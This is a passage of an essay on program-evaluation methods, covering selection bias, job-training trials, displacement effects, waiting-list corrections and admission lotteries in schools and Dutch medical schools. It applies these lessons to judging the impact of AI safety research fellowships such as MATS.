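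Other methodologists have read the same data more favorably. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* cites the in-state comparisons as a success because whole groups from nearby offices had similar earnings before the program, leaving little to adjust. Both readings are defensible, since estimates from nearby sites were accurate on average but an evaluator with only one site could still be badly wrong. But the programs were mandatory, so the test involved differences between places and hardly any between people who seek out a program and people who do not. Bloom and colleagues cautioned that their findings might not carry over to voluntary programs.

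### Three parts of the bias

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) program, which was voluntary, was the main federal training program for disadvantaged Americans from 1982 to 1998. Its trial randomly assigned 20,601 people at 16 sites, according to *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2006). In 1997, James Heckman, Hidehiko Ichimura and Petra Todd used the trial to study where the bias in non-experimental estimates comes from, splitting it into three parts. Jeffrey Smith joined them for a sequel in 1998. *Nonexperimental Impact Evaluations* (Jung and Pirog, 2011) describes the method.

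The split is easiest to see with the invented fellowship from the first section, where 65% of fellows would have had safety jobs anyway and 30% of rejected applicants had them, for a selection bias of 35 points. Suppose application files sort people into four types:

| Type of applicant | Share of fellows | Fellows' rate without the program | Share of rejected | Rejected applicants' rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
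| Published researcher | 20% | 85% | 0% | – |
| Some research experience | 60% | 65% | 20% | 50% |
| Coursework only | 20% | 45% | 60% | 30% |
| No relevant background | 0% | – | 20% | 10% |

For each type, let *f* and *r* be its shares among fellows and rejected applicants, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the two groups' rates of safety employment without the program. The bias is the sum of *f m*₁ − *r m*₀ over all types, and it separates as follows:

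- Non-overlap comes from types found in only one group: 0.2 × 85 − 0.2 × 10 = 15 points.
- Different weighting comes from types found in both groups but in different proportions. It is the sum of (*f* − *r*) *m*₀ over the shared types: 0.4 × 50 − 0.4 × 30 = 8 points.
- Unobserved differences are what remains between people of the same type. They are the sum of *f* (*m*₁ − *m*₀) over the shared types: 0.6 × 15 + 0.2 × 15 = 12 points.

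An evaluator can remove the lack of overlap by dropping the published researchers and the applicants with no background, which leaves 80 of every 100 fellows. The evaluator can then weight the remaining rejected applicants to match these fellows' mix of backgrounds. The estimate for these fellows is still 15 points too high. If the program's true effect on them is 15 points, the evaluator will report an effect of 30.

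With the JTPA data, Heckman and his coauthors compared the randomized controls with several other groups. People who had won a place but never showed up closely resembled participants on recorded traits, so most of the bias from using them as a comparison group came from unobserved differences. Eligible people in the same area who had not applied differed more on recorded traits. Matching and reweighting reduced that bias but did not eliminate it. People from a national survey differed from participants on recorded traits about as much as the local non-applicants did, but their unobserved differences were larger, partly because they lived in other labor markets and answered different questionnaires.

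Jung and Pirog note that much of the bias LaLonde found came from non-overlap and weighting, which an evaluator can fix. The bias that remains can still be larger than the program's effect. When LaLonde's original sample of men was compared with the Population Survey, trimming and adjustment left about an eighth of the raw error, which was still larger than the program's estimated effect.

### Studies in which adjustment worked

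The best evidence that adjustment can work comes from an experiment designed to test it. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, randomly assigned 445 psychology students either to a randomized trial (235 students) or to a group that could choose their lesson (210 students). Students in the trial were randomly assigned a short lesson in mathematics or vocabulary. In the other group, 62% chose vocabulary and 38% chose mathematics. Students in both groups attended the same sessions and took the same test, so the groups differed only in whether students chose their lesson.

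The students who chose did better at what they had picked, which inflated the apparent effects. Regression on a long list of background measures removed most of the excess:

| | Effect of the math lesson on math score | Effect of the vocabulary lesson on vocabulary score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomized students | 4.01 | 8.25 |
| Students who chose, unadjusted | 5.01 | 9.00 |
| Adjusted for all measures | 3.85 | 8.21 |
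| Adjusted by propensity score for sex, age, marital status and race | 4.84 | 8.77 |

The full adjustment removed 84% of the estimated bias in mathematics and 94% in vocabulary, while the demographic adjustment removed 17% and 30%. The full adjustment worked because the researchers had thought beforehand about why students would choose each lesson. They asked how much students liked mathematics and whether they preferred literature, and the answers predicted both the choice of lesson and the test scores. The demographic adjustment made the groups look alike on the traits it used, so an evaluator with only those traits would have had no warning that most of the bias remained.

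The percentages are less precise than they sound. The original gaps of 1.00 and 0.75 points were each less than two standard errors from zero, so it is uncertain how much bias there was to remove. The study was also an easy case, because the lesson lasted about 15 minutes, students took the test straight afterward, almost nobody dropped out, and no admissions committee was choosing among them. The study still shows that adjustment can work when researchers measure people's reasons for choosing.

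A review from the same year covered 12 newer within-study comparisons, only two of which involved job training. In eight of the 12, the non-experimental estimate came reasonably close to the trial's. Two others gave mixed results, and in the remaining two the estimates disagreed. Three of the eight studied admission by a cutoff score, a design covered in a later section.

Another success was an evaluation of a remedial writing course at a large American university. Its comparison group consisted of students who had applied too late for the trial or whom the researchers couldn't reach over the summer, and whose admission test scores fell in the same narrow band. The estimated effect on a test of written English was almost 0.6 standard deviations in both the trial and the comparison. The late applicants were a good stand-in for the trial's control group, probably because applying late had little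 to do with how well someone would learn to write.

PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty program, shows why it helps to know a program's admission rule. In one comparison group, 58% of poor children aged 13 to 16 were in school, against 48% of the trial's controls. The researchers had the same household measures that officials used to decide who was eligible, and adjusting for them removed essentially all of the gap. Adjusting only for standard survey items such as age, sex and schooling removed little of it.

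Readers have reason to discount the review's tally somewhat. One of its authors had run the student experiment, which the review counts as a success. The reviewers also knew the results when they judged the two contrary studies especially weak. Their criticisms look fair, since one of those studies compared schoolchildren's test scores but had no earlier scores to adjust for. But an evaluator without a benchmark has to decide whether her own study is one of the weak ones.

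### Asking participants what difference the program made

Participants' own estimates of a program's effect are also non-experimental, because anyone who says a program helped is comparing what happened with a guess at what would have happened without it. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, tested such judgments against trials of three programs: JTPA, Supported Work and Connecticut's Jobs First.

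In the JTPA trial, interviewers asked participants whether the program had helped them get a job or perform better at work. A trial can't measure the effect on a single person, so Smith and colleagues estimated individual effects in two ways. First, they used the trial to estimate the average effect for different kinds of people, and assigned each trainee the estimate for similar people. Second, they assumed that the program left everyone's place in the earnings ranking unchanged, and compared, say, the trainee at the 70th percentile with the control at the 70th percentile. If participants can judge their own gains, those with larger estimated effects should more often say that the program helped.

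JTPA and Supported Work showed essentially no such relationship. Jobs First showed a modest one, mainly among older participants, and Smith and colleagues suspect this was because its question was better worded.

A later version of *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox) reports, however, that JTPA participants were more likely to credit the program if they had received more intensive services, had good outcomes, or were doing better than before they enrolled. These are poor guides to the program's effect, though natural ones to use. The last is the before-and-after comparison that Ashenfelter's dip makes misleading.

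Participants may also have been thinking of benefits other than earnings. Someone who gained confidence or a friend could reasonably say that a program helped even if it didn't raise their earnings. But the JTPA question was specifically about work, which should have strengthened the link with earnings and employment. Errors in the estimated individual effects may have hidden a weak relationship between those effects and the answers, but they can't explain why the answers were correlated with service intensity and outcomes instead.

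This casts doubt on surveys like the one in which 78% of MATS respondents said a publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the program. A well-funded fellowship whose alumni do well would tend to get favorable answers whether or not it caused their success. Fellows may be better judges than disadvantaged job seekers were, particularly if they had another offer when they accepted. Asking about that offer at the time would be more informative than asking for an overall verdict two years later.

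### Rejected applicants at a fellowship

A fellowship that compares its fellows with rejected applicants has a better comparison group than LaLonde had. Both groups applied to the same program at the same time, using the same form, so the evaluator has the same types of background data on each. They are also looking for work in roughly the same job market, though some may need visas.

Outcomes also need to be measured the same way for admitted and rejected applicants. A program that surveys its alumni but looks up rejected applicants online would repeat the questionnaire problem. It could avoid most of that problem by looking up everyone's jobs and papers in public sources and having them coded by someone who doesn't know who was admitted.

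Earlier outcomes are less useful for evaluating fellowships than for evaluating job training. The job-training studies relied on past earnings because they predict future earnings well. The equivalent for a fellowship is past work or publication in the field, and many applicants are students or career changers who have none. Two people with no safety publications look the same on this measure even if one has spent a year trying to enter the field and the other applied on a whim. Earlier application scores, if the program kept them, would partly fill this gap for repeat applicants, who make up about a quarter of the MATS pool. Other applicants could report how many hours they had spent on safety research and what they would do if rejected, much as the psychology students reported how much they liked mathematics. Applicants might adjust their answers to impress the selectors, so the program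 should collect these answers separately and keep them out of the admissions decision.

The fellowship's biggest advantage is that it can record how it chose its fellows. Rubric scores, interview notes and mentors' rankings correspond to the intake ratings that improved the estimates in the 1995 study. The record has to include decisions that depart from the scores, which can be common even in formal systems. In a fellowship program of the U.S. National Institutes of Health, about one decision in eight between 1996 and 2008 went against the order of the review scores, according to *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*. If selectors overrule a score because an applicant seemed unusually driven, and nobody records that reason, the adjustment will not account for it.

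Even with complete records, matching on an admission score is impossible if a program admits everyone above a cutoff and nobody below it, because no rejected applicant has the same score as a fellow. For matching to work, chance must have led to some applicants being admitted and others with the same score being rejected, for example because one mentor had room for four fellows and another for only one.

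The 63 people on MATS's waitlist for summer 2026 come close to this, since at least one mentor or research stream had ranked each of them. They would be a much better comparison group than the other 2,000 or so unsuccessful applicants, provided the evaluator tracks anyone who later came off the waitlist. But the mentors may have had good reasons to rank them lower, and the welfare-to-work results suggest that small differences between groups can matter more by the fifth year than by the second.

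## What job-training trials found about effects, substitutes and displaced workers

The randomized trials that served as benchmarks for other methods also measured whether job training works. Their estimated effects on earnings range from an apparent loss in a large federal program to a gain of more than a third in a selective one. These estimates are easy to misread because some people in the control group find training elsewhere, and some participants take jobs that other people would have gotten.

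### Federal programs for disadvantaged workers

The JTPA trial covered only 16 of the program's more than 600 training centers. In *The Sensitivity of Experimental Impact Estimates*, Heckman and Smith (2000) examined its results for 2,558 young men and 3,132 young women. Over the 18 months after random assignment, young men offered the program earned $854 less than the controls, a statistically significant difference. The effect on young women was negligible. Congress responded by cutting the program's youth budget from $540 million in 1994 to $110 million in 1995.

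The estimated loss for young men became statistically insignificant when the top 4% of earnings in each month were dropped. A second official report, which used unemployment insurance records as well as surveys, found no significant losses among young men. The service that worked best for adult women also differed between the two reports. Heckman and Smith concluded that JTPA was more likely to have had no effect on young men's earnings than to have reduced them. The evidence of harm was weak, but the cut may still have been defensible, because a program with no effect would be a poor use of $540 million.

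Results from individual centers varied even more. The average center had 117 young men in the trial, about as many as a MATS cohort, and the estimates for young men ranged from a loss of $6,555 to a gain of $4,433. Of the 30 estimates for young men and young women at individual centers, only one differed significantly from zero, so a ranking of the centers by these estimates would mostly have reflected noise. The centers may not have been typical, since the researchers had to approach more than 200 to find 16 that would take part.

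Job Corps, which trains disadvantaged young people at residential centers, did somewhat better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Job Corps trial found an earnings gain of less than 10% three to four years after random assignment. Jobstart, a similar program without the residential centers, lowered young men's earnings and had a negligible effect on young women's.

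### Sector training and the effect of screening first

Sector programs train people for jobs in one industry, such as health care or information technology, and work closely with employers there. Katz and colleagues reviewed four evaluations of eight such programs, with 6,465 participants in all. The estimates below are effects of being offered a place, whether or not the person attended.

| Evaluation | Effect on earnings in year 2 | Latest effect on earnings |
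| --- | --- | --- |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (three programs) | +29% | No later follow-up |
| WorkAdvance (four providers) | +14% | +12% in years 6–7 |
| Year Up | +39% | +34% in year 5 |
| Project QUEST | Slightly negative | +15% in year 11 |

Year Up gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes and then a six-month internship, often at a large company. Project QUEST supports students, mostly Hispanic women, through one to three years of health care training at community colleges. Most were still studying in the second year, which explains the early loss of earnings. The gains in all three long follow-ups are unusual, because the effects of earlier training programs tended to fade. Arnold Ventures' *Long-term follow-up of the WorkAdvance study* describes a 2021–2025 grant to track the WorkAdvance participants for longer.

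Per Scholas, a New York provider of technology training, took part in two of the evaluations. It raised second-year earnings by 35% for people who entered around 2004 and by 26% for those who entered around 2012. Repeating a result with new applicants and a different curriculum is stronger evidence than one good trial. But St. Nick's Alliance, which followed the same WorkAdvance model in the same city, had little effect on earnings, so adopting a successful program's design does not guarantee its results.

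All eight programs screened applicants before randomizing. WorkAdvance providers, for example, required sixth- to tenth-grade reading and math or a high school diploma, and applicants had to attend interviews and other sessions that probably discouraged the less motivated. Because the controls had passed the same screen as the participants, selection cannot explain the difference in outcomes between the two groups. A program can choose promising people and still help them a lot.

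The estimates apply only to people who passed the screen. Screening may have raised the effects by selecting people who were ready to use the training, or lowered them by selecting people who would have done well without it. The trials can't show which happened because they did not randomize anyone who failed the screen.

There is also little reason to expect similar gains from an AI safety fellowship. Most sector trainees had no college degree, and the programs helped them reach well-paid jobs that employers might not otherwise have considered them for. Many applicants to a research fellowship already have strong credentials, which leaves less room for improvement. The sector programs that did well may also be unusual. Andersson, Holzer and colleagues (2024) note in *Does Federally Funded Job Training Work?* that only some trials have found larger gains from sector training than from ordinary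 federal training, and that the programs evaluated remain small.

### Placement rates as a guide to effects

The sector trials also show how little a program's placement rate reveals about its effect. Year Up and Project QUEST look equally successful if one counts how many participants ended up in jobs paying about $15 an hour or more:

| Outcome | Program group | Control group | Effect of the offer |
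| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year Up: earning at least $15 an hour at 18 months | 46% | 15% | 31 points |
| Project QUEST: earning over $15 an hour in year 6 | 46% | 34% | 11 points |
| Year Up: working in a targeted occupation in year 2 | 46% | 18% | 28 points |
| Project QUEST: working in health care in year 6 | 43% | 31% | 12 points |

(The effects come from unrounded figures, so one differs slightly from the gap shown.) Year Up's effect was more than twice as large on both outcomes, but we can see this only by comparing each program with its control group. The table shows that two programs with the same placement rate can have very different effects. It can't show which program was better, because the follow-up dates and participants differ.

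Certificates are no better at predicting effects on earnings. By the follow-up surveys, 68% of the Project QUEST group had a health care certificate, 54% of the Per Scholas group in WorkAdvance had a credential in their field, and 37% of the Year Up group did. Year Up had the largest effect on earnings, although Per Scholas had the largest effect on certificates, at about 45 percentage points.

Rewarding high placement rates can make the problem worse. The Workforce Investment Act, which replaced JTPA, rewarded states and local offices mainly for their participants' measured outcomes. Andersson and colleagues point out that this may have encouraged offices to "cream-skim", or enroll people who were likely to do well regardless. Among those enrolled, though, the same incentive may have led offices to spend training money on people who were unlikely to find good jobs without it. An AI safety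 program can rarely offset cream-skimming this way because it gives everyone it admits roughly the same fellowship. If a funder judges the program by its placement rate, the easiest way to raise that rate is to admit people who are already close to being hired.

### When the control group finds training elsewhere

People kept out of a program by lottery can still find similar training elsewhere, which is called control-group substitution. JTPA staff recommended services to applicants before the lottery. Among young women recommended for classroom training, 58.6% of the program group and 40.1% of the controls received some in the next 18 months. Among young men, the figures were 55.1% and 34.5%. Substitution was common because JTPA was rarely the only source of subsidized training in an area.

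The trial therefore compared JTPA with the next best option rather than with nothing. The offer raised the share of young women who got classroom training by only 18.5 percentage points, so even very useful training could have produced a small difference in earnings. *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments* (Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues, 2000) emphasizes that finding a program no better than close substitutes does not show that the training itself is useless.

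An evaluator can try to recover the effect of training compared with no training. Let *p* be the share of the program group that gets trained, *q* the share of the control group that gets trained, and *d* the effect of training on earnings. If *d* is the same for everyone, then

effect of the offer = (*p* − *q*) × *d*

and dividing the effect of the offer by *p* − *q* gives *d*. (The usual correction for people who turn down their place is the special case in which *q* is zero.) For young men recommended for classroom training, the offer raised earnings by an estimated $334 in the first year after training. The correction turns this into $1,883. But it also raises the standard error from $511 to $2,877, so the larger number is no better evidence that training works.

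Heckman and Smith also compared people in the program group who got classroom training with those who did not, which suggested gains of about $1,650 for both young men and young women. These estimates are more precise, but they bring back selection bias, since people who complete training may differ from those who drop out. Heckman and Smith concluded that classroom training raised earnings compared with no training, though probably not by enough to justify its cost. For young women, this conclusion depends entirely on the non-experimental estimates, because the randomized estimate was slightly negative both before and after the correction.

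Substitution would probably be common in a trial of an AI safety fellowship, since people who lose the lottery can apply to several others. In the invented fellowship's lottery, 80% of the winners and 65% of the losers got safety jobs. Suppose that 40% of the losers attended a similar fellowship, and that any such fellowship raises a person's chance of getting a safety job by the same amount. Dividing the 15-point gap by 0.6 gives an effect of 25 points, so 55% would have had safety jobs without any fellowship.

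A funder deciding whether to add this fellowship to the existing ones might use the 15-point figure, while a funder deciding whether fellowships are worth having at all would want the 25-point figure. But 15 points would understate the new program's effect if the other fellowships were full. In that case, each loser who got into one took a place from another applicant, who may have gone without. The new program would then have increased the total number of people trained by more than the comparison of winners and losers suggests.

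People in the control group can also join the same program later. An early trial of Year Up had 102 people in the program group and 41 controls, who could reapply after ten months. About 30% of the controls took part in Year Up in the second and third years. The estimated earnings gain was 64% in year 2, 34% in year 3 and 12% in year 4. Chance could explain much of this decline because there were so few controls. But the much larger Year Up trial still found a 34% gain in year 5, so the decline may well be partly due to controls joining the program. Many MATS applicants have applied before, so a fellowship trial would probably face the same problem unless the program asked the control group to wait before reapplying.

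### Displacement in a French trial

A trial can correctly measure a program's effect on its participants and still overstate its overall benefit, because a participant who takes a job that someone else would have had doesn't increase the number of people employed. If the displaced person is in the control group, the trial also overstates the effect on participants, because the control group does worse than it would have without the program.

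*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial in France designed to measure displacement. The program offered intensive job-search counseling to young people with at least two years of higher education who had been out of work or underemployed for six months or more. Private agencies provided the counseling and earned most of their fee only if the client found a lasting job and kept it.

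The researchers randomized in two stages. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local labor markets a share of job seekers to be offered the program: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which job seekers in each area would get the offer. Unlike an ordinary trial, this design included job seekers in areas where nobody received the offer. Comparing them with job seekers in the other areas who did not get the offer shows whether the program harmed those left out.

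After eight months, people who received the offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas who did not. But the people who did not receive it were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than job seekers in areas without the program. The people who received the offer were therefore only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than if the program had not existed. An ordinary trial that randomized within areas would have measured an effect of 2.5 points.

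Even that advantage was gone after twelve months, according to J-PAL. Only 35% of people offered the program enrolled, so the rest may have faced stiffer competition without getting any counseling. In the most competitive job markets, people in program areas who didn't receive the offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have lasting work than their counterparts in areas without the program.

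The 2.1-point estimate was statistically significant only at the 10% level, and Crépon and colleagues could not show that the harm grew with the share of people treated, as one would expect if displacement caused it. They thought the study might have been too small to detect that pattern. Among earlier studies, an evaluation of a British youth program found no significant effect on untreated young people, but a Danish trial found signs of substantial harm to those left out. The French trial is still the strongest evidence here because it randomly assigned the share of people treated in each area.

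Displacement should be smaller when employers struggle to fill jobs. Katz and colleagues argue that sector programs limit it by training people for growing industries, and that workers who lose out on those better-paid jobs usually have good alternatives. Their argument is plausible. Training that gives workers new skills may also increase what the economy produces, whereas faster job search may only change who gets hired first. But the sector trials randomized individuals, so they provide no direct evidence on displacement.

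### Would someone else have filled the AI safety job?

A placement from an AI safety program adds a person to the field only if the fellow would not have entered it anyway and the employer would not have hired someone equally good. A lottery among applicants lets evaluators test the first condition but not the second.

Suppose the invented lottery has equal numbers of winners and losers, who compete only with each other for a fixed number of openings. Without the fellowship, 72.5% of each group would have had those jobs, which is the average of 80% and 65%. The estimated effect would be 15 points even though the program added nobody to the field.

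In practice, the losers would be a small part of the competition for safety jobs, so most displaced people would be outside the trial. The 15-point estimate of the effect on fellows would then be roughly right, but it could still greatly overstate how much the field grew. In the first section, the invented fellowship cost about $267,000 for each of the 15 people who would not otherwise have had safety jobs. If employers would otherwise have filled ten of those jobs with equally good candidates, and those candidates do not enter the field another way, the program has added only five people, at $800,000 each.

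How much a program displaces other workers depends on which kinds of workers AI safety employers are short of. Weronika Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and suggests that the field is short of senior mentors, experienced operators and grantmakers. If that's right, a program that adds one more junior researcher may mainly increase competition for junior jobs. A program that prepares someone to lead a new research team could reduce that competition, because the team would create jobs for other people. The founder of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. This is a participant's own guess at the counterfactual, and a new organization may compete with existing ones for funding. But a count of alumni placements would miss this kind of benefit.

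AI safety programs could not easily copy the French design, because it needed many separate labor markets and safety organizations recruit from much the same international pool. Evaluators could instead ask hiring managers, when they hire a fellow, who the runner-up was and what they would have done if the fellow had not applied. Their answers would also be judgments about a hypothetical, but the managers would have just compared the candidates and could consult the interview scores. Records of how long jobs stay open and how often employers readvertise them would help show whether good candidates are scarce.

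Defenders of the programs reply that selection is itself useful to employers. A fellowship that sorts through 2,000 applications saves employers some of that work, and they can take admission as a sign that a candidate is promising. This could be valuable even if the fellowship never changed who entered the field. To estimate the benefit, employers could report how much staff time they save and how much sooner they fill jobs.

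But a program could give employers much of the information that a fellowship conveys, at far lower cost, by telling them about everyone who passed its screen, including applicants it had no place for. Relying on admission as a signal can also cause displacement. If a lottery admits one of two equally able applicants and an employer then hires the winner because of the fellowship on her résumé, the trial will record a benefit to her, although the employer would have done just as well with the loser.

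## Admission lotteries in schools and universities

Researchers who ran the job-training trials had to persuade program staff to admit applicants at random. Some schools and universities already do this through admission lotteries when they have more applicants than places. Economists can then follow the winners and losers for years, sometimes decades, without setting up a trial.

### Who belongs in the comparison

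Only applicants whose admission depends on the draw belong in the comparison. Many schools guarantee places to certain children, such as siblings of current pupils. If an evaluator counted these children as winners, more of the winners than the losers would come from families who already knew and liked the school.

A school may also hold several draws, one for each grade and year, with different odds, so the evaluator has to compare winners with losers of the same draw. Suppose a school has no effect on whether its pupils go to college, and holds two draws with 100 applicants each. The first has 80 places, and 70% of its applicants would go to college whichever school they attended. The second has 20 places, and 40% of its applicants would go to college.

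Of the 100 winners, 80 come from the first draw, so 64% of winners go to college. Only 20 of the 100 losers come from the first draw, so 46% of losers go. The 18-point gap is entirely selection bias, even though both draws were random. Within each draw, winners and losers go to college at the same rate (70% in the first and 40% in the second), so averaging the within-draw gaps gives the correct effect, zero.

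### From the effect of the offer to the effect on compliers

A lottery decides who gets an offer, but some winners go elsewhere and some losers get in later. Comparing those who attended with those who did not would bring selection bias back. Evaluators therefore start by comparing all the winners with all the losers, which gives the effect of the offer, also called the intention-to-treat effect.

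The correction for substitution in job training divided this effect by the gap in training rates, and assumed that training helped everyone equally. An evaluator can drop that assumption by settling for the effect on one group of applicants. Applicants fall into three types:

- Always-takers attend whether they win or lose. Call their share *a*.
- Never-takers do not attend even if they win.
- Compliers attend if they win and do not attend if they lose. Call their share *c*.

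The draw spreads the types evenly between winners and losers, on average. The attendance rate is therefore *a* + *c* among winners and *a* among losers, and the gap between the two rates is *c*. Winning doesn't change whether always-takers and never-takers attend, so it should not change their outcomes either. The whole effect of the offer comes from compliers:

effect of the offer = *c* × effect on compliers

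effect on compliers = effect of the offer ÷ (winners' attendance rate − losers' attendance rate)

Suppose winners score 8 points higher than losers on a test, and 90% of winners and 20% of losers attend the school. Then 20% of applicants are always-takers, 10% are never-takers and 70% are compliers, and the effect on compliers is 8 / 0.7 = 11.4 points. Economists call the effect on compliers the local average treatment effect. Nobody can identify individual compliers, because a winner who attends might be a complier or an always-taker.

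Besides a fair draw, the calculation requires two assumptions. The first, which is rarely in doubt, is that nobody would attend if they lost but not if they won. The second is that the result of the draw affects people only by changing whether they attend. This would fail if losing discouraged people enough to harm their later work. As with the correction for substitution, the division enlarges the standard error along with the estimate.

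### Waiting lists

When winners decline their places, schools often make further offers in the random order of the draw. De Chaisemartin and Behaghel (2015), in *Estimating the effect of treatments allocated by randomized waiting lists*, found 43 articles that studied programs with such lists. In 22 of them, researchers compared everyone who ever got an offer with everyone who never did. This comparison is slightly biased because schools stop making offers once someone takes the last place, so the last person to get an offer always accepts.

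Their example has three places and five applicants, one of whom would decline an offer. The school makes offers in random order until the places are filled. If the applicant who would decline comes fourth or fifth, the school makes three offers. All three people with offers would accept, but only one of the two left over would. If she comes first, second or third, the school makes four offers. Three of those four would accept, and so would the one person left over. Averaged over the five possible positions, 85% of people with offers would accept a place, compared with 80% of people without one. If people who accept places tend to be more committed than people who decline them, the group with offers starts with an advantage.

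One solution is to compare the first three names on the list with the rest, whatever happens afterward. This is unbiased but imprecise, because some of the rest later get places. De Chaisemartin and Behaghel instead give each person who accepts a weight of 1 − 1/*S*, where *S* is the number of places, or two-thirds in the example. This has the same effect as removing one accepter from the group with offers. They also weight each list by its number of applicants, because the usual regression gives extra weight to the lists where the imbalance is worst. In their simulations, the variance of their estimate was 28% to 57% smaller than the variance from comparing the first names with the rest.

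The bias is smaller when the lists are longer. Their formula implies that, with many lists like the one in the example, the bias equals 14% of the difference between how accepters and decliners would have done without the program. With 40 applicants, 30 potential accepters and 20 places per list, it falls to about 2%. A fellowship that held a separate draw for each mentor's two or three places would need the correction, but one that held a single draw for a whole cohort would hardly need it.

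De Chaisemartin and Behaghel also reanalyzed a trial of agricultural training for former fighters in Liberia, which used 70 small waiting lists. The correction barely changed the estimated effects on employment, but it made the estimated reduction in the men's interest in mercenary work 51% larger.

### Boston's charter schools and the measurement of school quality

Lotteries for charter schools, which are publicly funded but operate outside the ordinary school district, provide another way to test non-experimental methods. Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and colleagues (2011), in *Accountability and Flexibility in Public Schools*, used lotteries to study Boston's charter schools and its pilot schools, which have some of the same independence but remain in the district. Charter students in middle and high school made large gains in test scores. The estimates for pilot schools were mostly small and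 statistically insignificant, and a few were significantly negative.

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also estimated the charters' effects without the lotteries, by adjusting for differences between students. In a 2009 version of the study, these adjusted estimates were similar to the lottery estimates for the same schools. In a wider sample of charters, the adjusted estimates of the gains were smaller but still substantial.

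The adjustment therefore seems to have removed most of the selection bias, and the wider sample gave a lower estimate because it included less effective schools. An evaluator who had only the lottery result and the adjusted result for the wider sample could easily have blamed the gap on bias. Conditions for adjustment were also better than in LaLonde's study, since the students lived in one city and took the same state tests.

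School districts make a similar adjustment when they rank schools using value-added models, which compare schools' average test scores after adjusting for students' backgrounds and earlier scores. Lotteries can test these models' predictions. Suppose a model estimates that one school raises scores by 10 points more than the schools that lottery losers attend, and winning the lottery raises the chance of attending that school by 70 percentage points. Winners should then score 7 points higher than losers on average. If they score only 4 points higher, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the model's estimate of the school's advantage is too high.

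Such tests have given mixed results. *Using School Choice Lotteries to Test Measures of School Effectiveness* (Deming, 2014) found no statistically significant bias in models that used at least two years of earlier data, even with few other controls. But *Leveraging Lotteries for School Value-Added* (Angrist, Hull and colleagues, 2017) found evidence of bias when it tested conventional models against Boston's lotteries. The two results are compatible because failing to detect bias doesn't show that there is none, and because the studies covered different schools and students.

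Even biased estimates can be useful for choosing among schools. In simulations based on the Boston data, Angrist and colleagues found that decisions based on conventional value-added estimates would still produce substantial gains in achievement, and that combining those estimates with lottery results would produce larger gains. Biased estimates work for this purpose if schools differ by much more than the typical bias. They are less useful for finding out whether one particular school has any effect.

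Outcomes other than test scores also matter. *School Choice, School Quality, and Postsecondary Attainment* (Deming, Hastings and colleagues, 2014) studied a school choice lottery in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina. Winners who attended their first-choice school got further in college, and the gains were concentrated among girls. The gains tended to be larger when the first-choice school was better on several measures of quality, so those measures did help predict a later outcome.

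### The Dutch medical school lotteries

Admission to Dutch medical schools more closely resembles admission to selective career programs, because the applicants were strong students competing to enter a profession. The Netherlands has limited the number of medical students since 1976, and until 1999 a national lottery decided which applicants got in. *The returns to medical school in a regulated labor market* (Ketel, Leuven and colleagues, 2013) followed about 25,500 people who first applied between 1988 and 1999.

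The draw favored applicants with better grades. A school-leaving average of at least 8.5 out of 10 gave an applicant twice the weight of someone with an average between 7.0 and 7.5, and three times the weight of someone below 6.5. In practice, 73% of applications with averages from 8.0 to 8.5 succeeded, compared with 36% of those below 6.5. Winners therefore had better grades than losers on average, at 7.06 against 6.79. Ketel and colleagues dealt with this by comparing people who first applied in the same year and fell in the same grade band, since they all had the same chance. (They left out the top band because almost everyone in it eventually got in.)

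Losers could try again, and 69% of them did. In the end, 83% of people who won their first lottery completed medical school, as did 41% of those who lost it. After the researchers compared people within each year and grade band, winning the first lottery raised the completion rate by about 39 percentage points. Dividing the effect of winning on earnings by this figure gives the effect of completing medical school on compliers:

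| Years since first lottery | Effect on annual earnings |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | −€1,300 |
| 6 | −€11,000 |
| 8 | +€20,300 |
| 11 | +€7,600 |
| 16 | +€25,200 |
| 20 | +€41,800 |
| 22 | +€39,400 |

An evaluator who stopped at six years would have concluded that medical school made people poorer, because many people in other fields had already finished their degrees and started work. The gain then shrank for a few years while many young doctors trained as specialists on nearly flat pay. *The returns to medical school* (2016), the published version of the study, reports that doctors earned at least 20% more in every year after graduation than they would have in their next-best occupation, and almost 50% more after 22 years. Ketel and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the limit on the number of doctors, and only a small part to longer hours or extra training. Because the limit was fixed,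 each winner took a place that another applicant could not have.

The earnings data came from government records instead of surveys, which made the study unusually complete. The researchers matched all but 60 of 25,551 people to a valid social security number, and those 60 were evenly divided between lottery winners and losers. The study could therefore have had little differential attrition, the unequal loss of people from the two groups during follow-up.

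Ketel and colleagues also checked whether disappointment alone could have lowered the losers' earnings. They looked at a similar lottery for a degree in international business, which doesn't lead to a protected profession. Completing that degree had a statistically significant effect on earnings in only one of 14 years. Losing a place in medicine may be more disappointing, but this is reasonable evidence that disappointment was not the main cause of the gap.

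### What a comparison without the Dutch lottery would have shown

The 2013 paper doesn't include an estimate made without the lottery, but it has evidence that suggests how one would have gone wrong. Earlier American researchers had measured doctors' earnings advantage by comparing them with members of other professions. One study put doctors' earnings 35% above dentists' and 139% above lawyers', so the estimated advantage depended mostly on which profession was used for comparison.

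Using dentists' earnings to estimate what doctors would otherwise have earned would have been especially misleading in the Netherlands, and could have hidden the doctors' gain completely. The Dutch lottery for dentistry showed a gain of about €50,000 a year between the seventh and thirteenth years, well above the gain from medicine over the same period. Ketel, Leuven and colleagues (2018), in *Do Dutch Dentists Extract Monopoly Rents?*, later found a gain of about that size in most years after graduation.

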